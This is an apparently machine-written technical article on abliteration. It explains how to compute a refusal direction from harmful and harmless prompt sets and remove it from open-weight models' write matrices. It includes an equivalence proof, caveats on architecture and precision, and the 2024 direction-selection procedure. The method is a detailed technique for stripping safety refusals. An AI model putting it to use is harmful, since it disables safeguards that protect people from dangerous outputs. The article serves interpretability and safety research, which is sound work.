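# Extracting the refusal direction and removing it from a model's weights

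## Refusal, the residual stream and the edit that removes it

Abliteration is a method for making a chat model stop refusing requests by editing its weights, the numbers set during training. It applies to open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Pre-training on a large body of text produces a model that can continue any passage, and further training turns it into an assistant that follows instructions but declines some of them, such as a request for help with a crime. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found that refusal in 13 open chat models depends heavily on one direction in the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Erasing the direction made the models refuse far fewer harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. A short matrix formula can erase the direction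 from the weights, so the change is stored in the saved file and the model needs no special software to run.

### The residual stream and the chat template

The models in question are transformers, stacks of layers that turn a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) into a probability for every possible next token. For each token the model keeps one vector, a list of several thousand numbers. Researchers call this vector the residual stream, because a layer does not replace it but adds something to it. The vector starts out as the token's embedding, an entry in a large table. Each layer then makes two additions:

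x̃ = x + Attention(x and the vectors of earlier tokens)

x(next layer) = x̃ + MLP(x̃)

The attention module brings in information from earlier tokens. The MLP, a small feed-forward network, works on each token's vector alone. Both modules typically read a normalised copy of the stream and finish by multiplying by an output matrix, which produces a vector of the same length as the stream that they then add to it. These output matrices and the embedding table are the write matrices, since everything in the residual stream got there through one of them. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the vector into next-token probabilities.

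All these steps are additions, so the vector at any depth is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of the earlier modules. This makes the edit possible, because a direction can enter the stream only through the embedding or a module's output.

A transformer only continues text, so a chat application has to mark where the user's message ends and the assistant's reply begins. It does this with a chat template, which puts fixed marker tokens around each message. The tokens between the end of the request and the start of the reply are called post-instruction tokens. Because attention draws only on earlier tokens, these are the first positions at which the model has processed the full request. They are also the same for every request, so if the vectors at one of them differ between two prompts, the difference must come from what the model has computed about the preceding text. This is why Arditi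 and colleagues take their measurements there.

### What it means for a concept to be a direction

A vector of several thousand numbers is a point in a space with that many dimensions, and a direction in this space is a vector of length one. Much interpretability research (the study of the inner workings of trained models) starts from the hypothesis that models represent many concepts linearly, meaning that the further an activation lies along a certain direction, the more strongly the concept is present. The dot product of the activation with the unit vector measures how far the activation lies along that direction.

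This involves two claims, and the first can be true without the second. The weaker claim is that the measurement predicts the concept, so an observer can tell a harmful prompt from a harmless one using the activation alone. The stronger claim is that the model's behaviour depends on the measured component, so changing that component changes what the model does. *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024), a forum post that preceded their paper, cites earlier work on the model Vicuna 13B in which directions for harmfulness sorted prompts with high accuracy. Appending a jailbreak suffix, a string of text that gets a model past its refusals, lowered the refusal rate but had little effect on the sorting accuracy. A direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts is therefore only a candidate for one that controls refusal, and testing it requires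 changing the component along that direction and observing whether the model's refusals change.

The candidate comes from a very simple calculation. The experimenter assembles two contrast sets, one of harmful prompts and one of harmless prompts, runs the model on both, and records the residual stream at one layer and one token position. The difference-in-means is

r = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless)

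and dividing r by its own length gives the unit vector r̂, the refusal direction. Suppose the stream had only two dimensions, the harmful prompts averaged (4, 5) and the harmless ones (1, 1). Then r = (3, 4), its length is 5, and r̂ = (0.6, 0.8). The length of r carries information too: it is the distance between the two averages.

Averaging reduces the influence of what is specific to single prompts and keeps what differs between the sets. This should include refusal, but it also includes any other systematic difference, such as subject matter or phrasing. Arditi and colleagues use "refusal direction" as a convenient label and acknowledge that the vector may represent harm, danger or no nameable concept. The success of one direction also does not show that it is the only one. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) describes four distinct refusal directions, and steering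 a model along each of them produces a different style of refusal.

### Four operations and a measure of side effects

Directional ablation removes the component along r̂ from an activation x:

x′ = x − r̂r̂ᵀx

The dot product r̂ᵀx is a single number that measures how much of r̂ is in x. Multiplying r̂ by that number gives the part of x that lies along r̂, which the formula subtracts from x. In the two-dimensional example, the activation (5, 0) has a component of 3 along r̂. Subtracting 3 × (0.6, 0.8) leaves (3.2, −2.4), which is perpendicular to r̂. The subtraction doesn't change the part of x that was already perpendicular to r̂. Arditi and colleagues apply this subtraction at every layer and every token position while the model runs, so that no module can restore the component for a later module to read.

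The operation sets the component along the refusal direction to zero for all prompts. This does not necessarily make harmful prompts look like harmless ones, because the harmless average can be nonzero (in the example it is 1.4). In the original experiments the component was already close to zero for most harmless prompts, so the difference was small, but it may be larger elsewhere. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) lists among the method's weaknesses that the direction carries part of the harmless mean, so removing it damages unrelated behaviour.

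Activation addition goes the other way:

x′ = x + r

To test whether the direction is enough to cause refusal, the experimenter adds the vector r at its original length, only at the layer it came from but at all token positions. The length matters because, at the position where r was measured, adding it to the average harmless activation gives exactly the average harmful activation. If the model then refuses harmless requests, the direction is more than a correlate of refusal. The other intervention tests whether refusal needs the direction.

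Weight orthogonalization applies the ablation formula to the write matrices instead of the activations:

W′ = W − r̂r̂ᵀW

Each column of W is a vector in the same space as the residual stream, and the formula subtracts each column's component along r̂. A column (5, 0) becomes (3.2, −2.4), just as the activation did. The edited matrix can then produce no output along r̂, whatever its input. Some versions multiply the subtracted term by a factor λ, and *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* gives the rule in that form, with λ = 1 for complete removal. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) treats directional ablation and weight orthogonalization as mathematically identical in effect but as different threat models. Directional ablation requires control over the software that runs the model, which has to intervene at every step. Weight orthogonalization changes the file once, and anyone who later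 loads the file gets the altered model, perhaps without knowing it. A short algebraic proof shows that the two methods are equivalent, under conditions that some newer architectures do not meet.

None of these formulas guarantees that the model will otherwise behave as before. A common check is the KL divergence (Kullback–Leibler divergence), which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. If the original model gives token t the probability p(t) and the edited model gives it q(t), the divergence is the sum over all tokens of p(t) × log(p(t)/q(t)). It is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they diverge. For example, if the original model gives one token 90% and another 10%, and the edited model gives each 50%, the divergence is about 0.37 using natural logs. Arditi and colleagues compute the divergence on harmless prompts, with and without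 ablation, and discard candidate directions whose removal changes the predictions too much. A low value suggests that next-token predictions have changed little, but it is much weaker evidence that the model can still carry out a long chain of arithmetic, in which small shifts can add up.

### Where the method and its name come from

Nina Panickssery, who then published as Nina Rimsky, proposed a refusal vector in *Red teaming language models via activation engineering* (2023), some months before the weight edit appeared. She intended it as a way of testing models. Red teaming usually means searching for prompts that make a model misbehave. She suggested changing the model's activations directly, reasoning that if a small change brings out unwanted behaviour, some prompt could probably bring it out too. She had other language models write questions, each with one answer that complied and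 one that declined, turned these into two-option multiple-choice items, and derived the vector from the activations on the two kinds of answer. Later work used the difference between harmful and harmless requests instead.

She then subtracted the vector from the residual stream of Llama-2-7b-chat, a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta, and saw the clearest effect at layers 10 to 20 of 32. The model described stereotypes that it would usually have declined to discuss, but many of its answers opened with assistant boilerplate and then said something odd, such as cheerfully declaring that it wanted to take over the world. She tried only a handful of questions and gave no refusal rates, and the effect lasted only while the software was subtracting the vector.

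Arditi and Obeso began their work on refusal in a research programme under Panickssery's guidance, and they credit her in their paper with first proposing to extract a linear refusal direction. They first looked for a circuit, the specific attention heads and neurons that carry out refusal. They found rough outlines of one but learned little from it, so they turned to directions instead. Their post on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical writing on AI safety, appeared on April 27, 2024, and already contained the ablation and the weight edit. Extracting directions from differences of means was common practice by then, so after a discussion in the comments the post's writers added a section on what was new and what was established. Arditi and colleagues released the full paper on June 17, and it appeared in the main track of NeurIPS 2024, a large machine-learning conference.

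By then the method had a popular name. failspy, a user of Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, coined "abliterate" as a tag for his own uploads. He says other people were using "orthogonalization" or "Orthogonal Activation Steering", and that he did not expect his tag to become the method's name. The model card of *Meta Llama 3 8B Instruct abliterated v3* explains the word as a blend of "ablate" and "obliterated", chosen to distinguish these models from "uncensored" models whose behaviour comes from fine-tuning. A tutorial on the same site, *Uncensor any LLM with abliteration* (2024), used the name on June 13, four days before the paper came out. When a reader complained about the word and suggested "debridement", the tutorial's writer, mlabonne, replied that failspy was responsible for it.

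The term "abliteration" has since broadened. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* reserves "classic abliteration" for the basic recipe of difference-in-means and orthogonalization, and treats it as one variant among several. Practitioners also use the word for removing other features, though it usually refers to removing refusal.

### Why researchers study it

People knew before 2024 that fine-tuning a model on harmful examples could cheaply undo its safety training. Fine-tuning requires harmful questions paired with compliant answers, and gradient training, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to make those answers more likely. Abliteration requires neither. The experimenter needs only prompts and enough computing power to run the model and apply the formula. For developers who release weights, this raises the question of how much protection refusal training gives against someone who has no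 examples of the forbidden output and does no training.

Arditi and colleagues argued that publishing the method added no new risk, because fine-tuning attacks already existed and every chat model they studied had a public base version without safety training. That argument is fairly strong for those models but weaker for a model released only in its chat form. A cheaper attack may also attract people who would never have bothered with a more expensive one. *LLM Abliteration Prevention Via Refusal Aliases*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, calls the method a prominent safety concern because a small set of contrasting prompts is enough to carry it out. It proposes altering the weights in advance so that the direction is harder to extract.

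Removing refusal does not add knowledge to a model. Failspy reports that after an aggressive edit, Phi-3, a Microsoft model trained on carefully selected text, stopped refusing but still could not produce material it had apparently never learned, whereas Llama could. This is one practitioner's impression rather than a measurement, but it is consistent with the edit, which only removes a component from the write matrices.

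Refusal also impedes some research, and Young (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods*, gives cognitive modelling, adversarial testing and security analysis as examples. It may also hide other behaviour. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), researchers add a vector for a concept, such as "bread", to a model's residual stream and ask the model whether it detects an injected thought. Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, reported an injection in 10.8% of the trials that had one. With its refusal direction ablated, the figure rose to 63.8%. The share of trials in which it both reported an injection and named the concept rose from 4.6% to 24.1%. The researchers hypothesise that training a model to refuse also teaches it to deny having thoughts or internal states, and that this denial hides a real ability to notice the injected concept.

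The edited model is slightly more prone to say yes when there is nothing to detect. False reports on trials without an injection rose from 0% to 7.3%, but this increase is small compared with the gain. The base model, by contrast, agrees indiscriminately, reporting an injection in roughly 40% of trials whether or not there was one. Ablation gave similar results in four other models of 8 to 32 billion parameters, as did fine-tuning the chat models to affirm that they have internal states. At higher injection strengths the ablated Gemma lost coherence, so the researchers had to make their comparison at a weaker setting than the one that had worked best for the original model.

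## Why editing the weights matches ablating activations

Arditi and colleagues prove in Appendix E that directional ablation and weight orthogonalization produce the same activations and therefore the same output. In a forum comment, Arditi called the weight edit "just a nice trick" for putting the ablation into the weights, and considered it a small step from one to the other. The equivalence is still useful because a researcher can test a direction on a running model, where the change is easy to undo, and expect the edited model to behave identically. The equivalence depends on several conditions, and some published versions of the edit violate more than one.

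### The identity for one matrix

Write P for the operation that removes the component along r̂, so that Px = x − r̂r̂ᵀx. Let W be a module's output matrix and a the vector that the module multiplies by it. The grouping of factors makes no difference in matrix multiplication, so

P(Wa) = (PW)a

Activation ablation computes the model's usual output Wa and then removes the component along r̂. Weight orthogonalization instead uses the matrix PW = W − r̂r̂ᵀW. For a single matrix, the two match because P(Wa) = (PW)a. Khemais (2026) extends this to the rest of the network in *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation*. If one component's output is the same under both methods, everything computed from it is the same too, so the methods agree at every point in the model. The match is exact and holds for any direction, however the experimenter obtained it.

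P has to stand to the left of W. On the right, WP removes a component from the matrix's input, and the output can still point along r̂. Published formulas differ, partly because some software treats vectors as rows and multiplies in the opposite order. *single direction vs low rank refusal in small llms*, a forum post, gives the edit as W − αWvvᵀ, where v is the refusal direction and α is a strength factor. That formula clears v from the output only under the row convention. Under the column convention, it stops the module from responding to the component of its input along v.

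### From one matrix to the whole model

The identity covers one output, but directional ablation acts on the residual stream, which is a sum of many outputs. msuiche points out in the blog post *Autoresearch* that no single matrix produces this sum, so the one-matrix argument is not enough by itself. Arditi and colleagues extend it by induction, showing that a statement is true at the start of the stream and that each write to the stream preserves it.

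Two copies of a model receive the same prompt. In the ablated copy, the software applies P to the stream after the embedding and after every write. The edited copy runs without intervention, but it has PW in place of every output matrix W and an embedding table with the component along r̂ removed. We need to prove that after each write, both copies have the same stream and that it has no component along r̂.

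The embedding is the base case, because the stream begins there. If the token's original embedding is e, the ablated copy converts it to Pe, and the edited copy looks up Pe directly in its table. The component of Pe along r̂ is

r̂ᵀ(e − r̂r̂ᵀe) = r̂ᵀe − r̂ᵀe = 0

where the second term simplifies because r̂ has length one.

For the inductive step, suppose that before some write both copies hold the same stream x at every token position, with r̂ᵀx = 0. The next module then receives the same input in both copies. The edit changed only its output matrix, so it computes the same vector a in both. The ablated copy adds Wa to the stream and applies P to the total:

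P(x + Wa) = Px + PWa = x + PWa

The edited copy adds the output of its edited matrix, which gives x + (PW)a. This equals the ablated result, Px + (PW)a, because x has no component along r̂ and so Px = x. The new stream also has no component along r̂, because neither x nor (PW)a has one.

The same argument applies to the next write, and so on through the last layer. Both copies then pass the same vector to the final matrix and assign the same probabilities to the next token. If they also choose tokens by the same rule and use the same random numbers, if any, they pick the same token, and the argument repeats from that token's embedding.

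Ablating activations has to be applied at every token position to match the weight edit. The edit changes what the model writes to the residual stream at all positions, and attention uses the vectors of earlier tokens, so ablating only at the last token would not be equivalent.

### A worked example

Suppose a model's residual stream has three dimensions, its refusal direction is r̂ = (0.6, 0.8, 0), and a token's embedding is (2, 1, 1). The model has one layer, which writes to the stream once. With its original output matrix, the layer writes (3, 1, −2) when it receives the ablated embedding. The original embedding's component along r̂ is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.0, and the component of the layer's write is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6.

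| Step | Ablating the stream | Editing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Look up the embedding | (2, 1, 1) | (0.8, −0.6, 1) |
| Ablate | (0.8, −0.6, 1) | no step needed |
| Compute the layer's write | (3, 1, −2) | (1.44, −1.08, −2) |
| Add it to the stream | (3.8, 0.4, −1) | (2.24, −1.68, −1) |
| Ablate | (2.24, −1.68, −1) | no step needed |

Both routes end at (2.24, −1.68, −1), whose component along r̂ is 1.344 − 1.344 = 0.

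If we edit only the layer and not the embedding table, and the layer's write otherwise stays the same, the stream ends at (2, 1, 1) + (1.44, −1.08, −2) = (3.44, −0.08, −1), which has a component of 2.0 along r̂. In a real model the write would probably change, since the layer now receives (2, 1, 1) instead of (0.8, −0.6, 1). The component would still be 2.0, because an edited matrix writes nothing along r̂ and so cannot cancel what is already there. A companion paper, *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (Khemais, 2026), makes the general point that deleting terms from a sum differs from projecting the whole sum, because the remaining terms keep whatever component they had.

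Leaving out the embedding is common. *On the Failure of Topic-Matched Contrast Baselines in Multi-Directional Refusal Abliteration* (2026) describes the standard method as editing the attention-output and MLP-output matrices. *WRDO* (2026), which combines many per-prompt directions into one, edits the same two kinds of matrix.

The algebra gives some reason to think that leaving the token embeddings unedited may often have little effect. The post-instruction tokens are the same for every request, so the component along r̂ that remains in their embeddings can't by itself distinguish a harmful request from a harmless one. But the embeddings of the request's own words vary, and attention can pass on information that depends on their component along r̂. The proof covers only the version of the edit that removes this component from the embeddings too.

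### What counts as a write

Everything the model adds to the stream is a write, including output biases, which are fixed vectors that some modules add to the product Wa. Editing W doesn't change these biases, so the experimenter has to remove their components along r̂ separately. Even small biases can matter because they add up across layers. If each MLP in a 40-layer model had a bias with a component of 0.1 along r̂, these biases would add a total of 4.0 to the stream along r̂ at every token.

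Some older transformers, such as GPT-2, also learn a vector for each position in the text and add it to the token's embedding. The stream then starts as e + p, where p is the position's vector, and the base case holds only if the edit covers both the token and position embedding tables. Most current chat models instead represent position by rotating vectors inside the attention module, which adds nothing to the stream and so needs no edit.

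A mixture-of-experts model replaces the single MLP in a layer with many small networks, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. Each expert has its own output matrix that writes to the stream. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* edits each expert's matrix separately in GPT-OSS-20B, an open mixture-of-experts model from OpenAI, using one shared direction. The router multiplies each expert's output by a number before the model adds the outputs together. The proof still holds, because scaling a vector cannot give it a component it lacked.

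The matrices that only read from the stream need no edit. They include the matrices attention uses to compute what to look for and what to copy, the input matrices of the MLP, the router, and the final matrix that produces next-token probabilities. By the induction, these matrices receive the same input in both copies of the model, so they give the same results.

A module in a fully ablated model can still receive input with a component along r̂, because the normalisation that precedes most modules often multiplies each coordinate by its own learned weight. For example, the ablated embedding (0.8, −0.6, 1) has no component along r̂, but weights of 2, 1 and 1 turn it into (1.6, −0.6, 1), which has a component of 0.48, ignoring the division by the vector's overall size. The weight-edited model and the model with ablated activations still agree, because they compute the same normalised vector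 and don't add it back to the stream. Post-norm models rescale what each module writes to the stream, which can restore the component after the edit, so the proof does not extend to them.

*How Fragile Is Safety Alignment at Frontier Scale?* (Shi, Chen and Shen, 2026) identifies two unstated assumptions that the original method makes about architecture. An experimenter must be able to list every write matrix, and the model must add all their outputs into a single stream. Ordinary transformers satisfy both, so there was little reason to mention them.

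Editing the weights can also match ablating activations in some recent models that keep several parallel streams for each token and mix them between layers. Shi and colleagues show that the component along the refusal direction stays at zero if the mixing only multiplies whole streams by numbers and adds them together. The component could come back if the mixing also rotated or rescaled the coordinates within a stream.

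### When the embedding table is also the output matrix

Many models save memory by using the same table for the token embeddings and the final matrix, which scores each candidate token by taking the dot product of its embedding with the normalised final residual stream. Editing the table to stop it writing the refusal direction into the stream therefore also changes how the model reads from the stream to score tokens. Directional ablation leaves the final matrix unchanged.

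Let n be the normalised final vector. The original score for a token with embedding e is eᵀn. With the edited table it is

(Pe)ᵀn = eᵀn − (r̂ᵀe)(r̂ᵀn)

The extra term is zero if n has no component along r̂. This holds when the final normalisation only divides the stream by a number, because the stream has no component along r̂ by then. If the normalisation weights the coordinates unequally, the scores can change.

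The worked example ended at (2.24, −1.68, −1). Multiplying by weights of 2, 1 and 1, and again leaving aside the division by overall size, gives (4.48, −1.68, −1), which has a component of 1.344 along r̂. A candidate token with embedding (2, 1, 1) has a component of 2.0 along r̂. It scores 6.28 with the original table and 3.592 with the edited one, and the difference of 2.688 is the product of the two components. Tokens whose embeddings have a large component along r̂ can therefore become more or less likely for a reason unrelated to the ablation. An exact match requires two tables, an edited one for the embeddings and the original for the scores.

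### When the ablation happens

The proof assumes that the ablated copy applies P after every write, including the attention module's write in the middle of a layer. Arditi and colleagues ablate at that point as well as between layers. Software that intervenes only at the end of each layer performs a different operation, because the MLP reads the stream before the component along the refusal direction is removed. That component can then affect the MLP's output in other directions, which the later subtraction doesn't change.

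Shi and colleagues found a difference of this kind in a 320-billion-parameter model. The model still refused 26.5% of harmful prompts when they ablated the refusal direction at layer boundaries, and 17.4% when they removed its component from each write.

Ablating at only some layers matches the full weight edit less closely, because later modules can restore the component along r̂. Editing only some layers has a similar weakness, as msuiche notes. A partial edit and a partial ablation of the same layers can still give different results. Ablating the stream at layer 20 removes everything accumulated along r̂ so far, while editing layer 20 changes only what that layer adds.

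### Partial strength

With a strength factor below 1, the edit removes only part of the component. *On the Failure of Topic-Matched Contrast Baselines in Multi-Directional Refusal Abliteration* describes a separate factor for each layer. At any strength other than 0 or 1, editing the weights and ablating the running stream generally give different results.

In the example, ablation at half strength reduces the embedding's component from 2.0 to 1.0. The layer then adds 2.6, which makes 3.6, and the next ablation halves the total to 1.8. The weight edit halves each write once, to 1.0 and 1.3, for a total of 2.3. The results differ by 0.5 because ablation halves the embedding's component twice.

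In general, let c₀ be the embedding's component along r̂, let c₁ to cₙ be those of the later writes, and let λ be the strength. The weight edit leaves

(1 − λ)(c₀ + c₁ + … + cₙ)

whereas ablating the stream after every write leaves

(1 − λ)ⁿ⁺¹c₀ + (1 − λ)ⁿc₁ + … + (1 − λ)cₙ

Both are zero when λ = 1, which is why the proof works at full strength. Below that, repeated ablation shrinks an early write again at every later step. If ten writes of 1.0 each total 10, half-strength editing leaves 5.0, but half-strength ablation leaves about 1.0, removing about 90% of the component. These sums hold the original writes fixed, whereas in a real model each module's write would also shift in response to its changed input.

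The mismatch goes away if the software subtracts the scaled refusal component from each module's output before adding that output to the stream. The one-matrix identity then holds at any strength λ, because (I − λr̂r̂ᵀ)(Wa) = ((I − λr̂r̂ᵀ)W)a, where I is the identity matrix. *single direction vs low rank refusal in small llms* uses the same symbol α in its runtime ablation and its weight edit, but its runtime ablation subtracts from the whole stream, so the two procedures match at α = 1 and can differ at other values.

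A strength above 1 reverses the component's sign. msuiche explains that a factor of 2 reflects an activation to the opposite side, and treats the factors in the weight edit and the activation formula as the same parameter. This is correct for the output of one matrix, but not for the running stream. When activations in the stream are edited with a factor of 2, the embedding's 2.0 becomes −2.0, the layer's write of 2.6 brings it to 0.6, and the next reflection makes it −0.6. The weight edit reverses both writes and leaves −4.6. The effect of a strength setting in one kind of intervention is therefore of little use for predicting the effect of the same number in the other.

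### A different direction at each layer

The difference-in-means varies from layer to layer, so some methods give each layer its own direction. *WRDO* does this and also sets a separate strength for each layer. With per-layer directions, the induction fails even at full strength, because it relies on Px = x, which means that the stream has already lost the component the next ablation would remove. If the direction changes between layers, earlier writes have lost their component along the old direction but may still have one along the new direction.

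The example can also use two directions, with r̂ = (0.6, 0.8, 0) still used for the embedding and s = (0.8, 0.6, 0) for the layer. The two directions are close, with a dot product of 0.96. Editing the embedding with r̂ gives (0.8, −0.6, 1), which has a component of 0.28 along s. Editing the layer's write with s gives (0.6, −0.8, −2), which has no component along s. Their sum, (1.4, −1.4, −1), still has the 0.28 component along s. Ablating the running stream along s after the layer's write would have removed it.

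Removing both directions from the embedding eliminates the 0.28, but it also changes the layer's input, which under ablation retains its component along s until after the write. The runtime intervention removes s from the stream at a particular depth. Edits to the write matrices cannot reproduce this in general, because a write matrix affects only what its own module adds.

This means that results from ablating a running model with per-layer directions don't predict how a model whose weights were edited with those directions will behave, though it doesn't make per-layer editing worse at reducing refusal.

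### Rounding

The proof assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round. msuiche compared the two sides of the one-matrix identity on a random 5,120 by 2,048 matrix. The largest gap was 0.00031 in 32-bit arithmetic and about 4 × 10⁻¹³ in 64-bit arithmetic. A gap that shrinks this much with extra precision comes from rounding. The outputs of such a matrix are typically around 45 in size, so even the larger gap is tiny. The two methods could still produce different text in a real model when two candidate tokens have almost equal scores, because a tiny difference can decide which token comes next, and all later text depends on that token.

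Storing the edited weights introduces another error. Models usually keep their weights in 16-bit or 8-bit formats, so the software rounds each entry of PW to a nearby value that the format can represent. The rounding errors point in all directions, including along r̂, so the saved matrix can write a little of what the edit removed. Shi and colleagues measured a leak of about 1% of the component in matrices stored in BF16, a 16-bit format, and a larger leak in 8-bit matrices. Ablation at runtime keeps this leak from building up because it subtracts the component again at every step.

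### What the proof leaves open

The proof holds for any unit vector r̂, including a random one or a direction for politeness or French. It shows that the two interventions compute the same function, but experiments are needed to show that this function refuses less. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), which studies behaviours other than refusal, used a random direction as a control. Removing that direction from a model changed the wording of 42 of 50 replies in one batch and 44 of 50 in another, but the behaviour under study persisted. Removing the direction fitted to that behaviour suppressed most of it.

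The proof also does not show that r̂ represents refusal, or that the model can no longer distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. The component along r̂ is zero throughout the residual stream, but the average activations for the two kinds of request may still differ along other directions, particularly at layers other than the one where the experimenter measured r̂.

The proof also compares the edited and ablated models only with each other, not with the original. Once the refusal direction is removed, later modules receive different inputs, and their outputs may change in every direction. Khemais stresses that the exact identity covers a component's own output, and that the further assumption that other components' outputs stay the same is generally false. These changes can damage unrelated abilities, and the equivalence guarantees only that both interventions cause the same damage.

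In some models that damage is severe. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) argues that setting a component to zero may produce an activation the model can't use, because zero may be far from any value that occurs in normal operation. In the paper's experiments, directional ablation made Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, a recurrent model, produce nonsense.

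## The 2024 experiment that extracted and selected one direction

The weight edit matches ablation for any direction, so abliteration works only if the experimenter has found a direction that controls refusal. Arditi and colleagues computed many candidate directions for each model, scored them on a small set of prompts, kept the best one and tested it on new prompts. The method spread well beyond research. Neel Nanda, who supervised the project, later wrote in a note under the team's forum post that Hugging Face hosted about 5,000 models with "abliterated" in their names.

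### The models and the prompts

The experiment covered 13 chat models from 2023 and 2024, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Four were Qwen models from Alibaba, two were Yi models from the Chinese company 01.AI, two were Gemma models from Google, and five were Llama-2 and Llama-3 models from Meta. Arditi and colleagues list Gemma and Llama as trained by preference optimisation, in which a model learns from comparisons between better and worse replies, and Qwen and Yi as trained by ordinary fine-tuning. A result that holds for all 13 is therefore unlikely to be a quirk of one company's training. The experiment provides no direct evidence about mixture-of-experts models or models that write out a chain of reasoning before answering, because it included neither.

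For each model, the researchers used 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts to compute the candidate directions, and another 32 of each kind to choose among them. The harmful training prompts came from AdvBench, MaliciousInstruct and TDC2023, three public collections of requests that a safe model should decline. The harmful validation prompts came from a fourth, HarmBench. All the harmless prompts came from Alpaca, a set of general instructions such as requests for lists or explanations. No prompt appeared in more than one of the training, validation and test sets. This matters because the best of many candidates on so few prompts will owe part of its score to luck, and the size of that part can be measured only on new prompts.

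When a forum reader questioned the quality of AdvBench, Arditi agreed that it was not the greatest dataset. The team used it because it contains many harmful instructions, and he thought that cleaner training prompts might improve the method. The two contrast sets also come from different sources, which adds differences unrelated to harm. The validation step offers some protection, because ablating a candidate that mostly captured writing style would probably have little effect on refusal, and the step would select a candidate with a larger effect instead.

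### One candidate for every layer and token position

The researchers calculated a difference-in-means at every layer and every post-instruction token, so a model with L layers and k post-instruction tokens has k × L candidate directions. They numbered the token positions backwards from the reply, so position −1 is the last token before the reply and position −2 is the token before that.

Nobody could know in advance which combination of layer and position would work. In their forum post, Arditi and colleagues roughly describe early layers as representing individual tokens, middle layers as building up more abstract features, and late layers as converting these features into the words of the reply. This suggests using a middle layer, but not which one. In the experiments for the post, the last position worked well for most models, but other positions in the template worked better for some.

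### Scoring refusal without writing a reply

The most reliable way to find out whether a model refuses is to let it write a full reply and check the text. With more than a hundred candidates per model and several tests for each, this would have been slow, since the model has to run once for every token it writes. Arditi and colleagues used a quicker measure that needs only one run per prompt. Chat models of that period opened most refusals with a few stock phrases, such as "I cannot" or "As an AI". For each model the researchers drew up a set R of tokens that usually start a refusal. For Llama-3, the set contained only the token "I". They then added up the probabilities that the model assigned to these tokens as the first token of its reply:

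P = sum of p(t) over all tokens t in R

and took the log-odds of the total:

refusal metric = log(P / (1 − P))

A score of 0 means that the model has a 50% probability of beginning its response with a refusal token. Probabilities of 99% and 1% give scores of about 4.6 and −4.6.

The logarithm helps distinguish candidates with similar probabilities. If ablating one direction leaves a 1% chance of a refusal token and ablating another leaves 0.01%, the probabilities differ by less than one percentage point, but the log-odds are −4.6 and −9.2. But a few extreme values can dominate an average of log-odds. If 31 validation prompts score −11 and one scores 7, the average is about −10.4, although the model would almost certainly still begin its reply to that last prompt with a refusal token.

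The measure also depends on the list of refusal tokens. "I" can begin a helpful reply, and a model might begin a refusal with a token that isn't on the list. *COSMIC* (Siu, Crispino and Yu, 2025) selects a direction by comparing activations instead of outputs, so it needs no such list. It compares them using cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point the same way. The paper reports that the resulting directions steer models about as well as those from earlier methods. It also reports that the method finds usable directions in weakly aligned models, where assumptions about how a refusal begins are less reliable.

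### The selection rule

Each candidate received three scores, which the researchers averaged over the 32 validation prompts of the relevant kind:

- The bypass score is the refusal metric on harmful prompts while the candidate is being ablated. Lower is better.
- The induction score is the refusal metric on harmless prompts while the candidate vector is being added at its own layer. Higher means more refusal.
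- The KL score is the KL divergence between the original and the ablated model on harmless prompts, measured at the last token of the prompt.

The rule selects the candidate with the lowest bypass score among those that have an induction score above 0, have a KL score below 0.1 and come from the first 80% of the layers.

The aim is a low bypass score, but removing a direction can also lower the score by breaking the model, since a model that produces gibberish doesn't begin its replies with "I cannot". The limit on the KL score excludes many such candidates by requiring the ablated model to begin its answers to harmless prompts in much the same way as the original. The limit still allows noticeable changes. If the original model gives one token a probability of 90% and another 10%, and the ablated model gives them 72% and 28%, the divergence is just under 0.1.

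The induction requirement discards directions that refusal may need but that do not produce it. A model must process a request to refuse it, so ablating a direction involved in reading any instruction might well lower the refusal rate. But adding that direction to harmless prompts would be unlikely to make the model refuse them.

Arditi and colleagues excluded the final fifth of the layers because they wanted a direction that acts before the model's wording is determined, and the refusal metric alone could not ensure this. In the last layers, the residual stream is close to the form that the final matrix converts into next-token scores, so a candidate from there might do little more than raise the score of the word "I". Ablating it would make "I" less likely and give an excellent bypass score, even if the model still refused but began with a different word.

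The team added some of these conditions after the April forum post, for which it had chosen the direction only by how well its removal bypassed refusal. In the comments on that post, a reader could reproduce the results for several models but had trouble with Llama 3. Arditi replied that the selection was "the most finicky part of our methodology" and the part he was least satisfied with. The full search in the paper is slower than taking the last token at a middle layer, but it still took only about an hour for the largest models.

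### Llama-3 8B as an example

Llama-3 8B has 32 layers, and its chat template puts five tokens between the end of the request and the start of the reply. These are an end-of-turn marker, a marker that opens a header, the word "assistant", a marker that closes the header, and a double line break. Five positions and 32 layers give 160 candidates, and the restriction on layers removes about 30 of them.

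The selected direction came from layer 12 at position −5, the marker that ends the user's turn and the first token after the request. Its bypass score was −9.715. If every harmful prompt had exactly this score, the refusal token would have a probability of about 0.006% on each one. The direction's induction score was 7.681, which corresponds to a probability of 99.95% on harmless prompts. Its KL score was 0.064, which is below the limit.

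The two interventions moved the metric between extremes, in opposite directions for the two kinds of prompt. The exact position may matter less than such precise numbers imply. In the forum discussion, Arditi reported that taking the direction from position −1, the double line break, worked well at layer 12 of the same model.

### Where the winning directions came from

The relative depth of the selected layer varied across the 13 models, from layer 21 of 80 to layer 62 of 80. These two extremes came from models of almost the same size. The following table gives seven of the results.

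| Model | Chosen layer | Depth | Token position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 70B | 21 of 80 | 26% | −1 |
| Llama-3 8B | 12 of 32 | 38% | −5 |
| Llama-2 7B | 14 of 32 | 44% | −1 |
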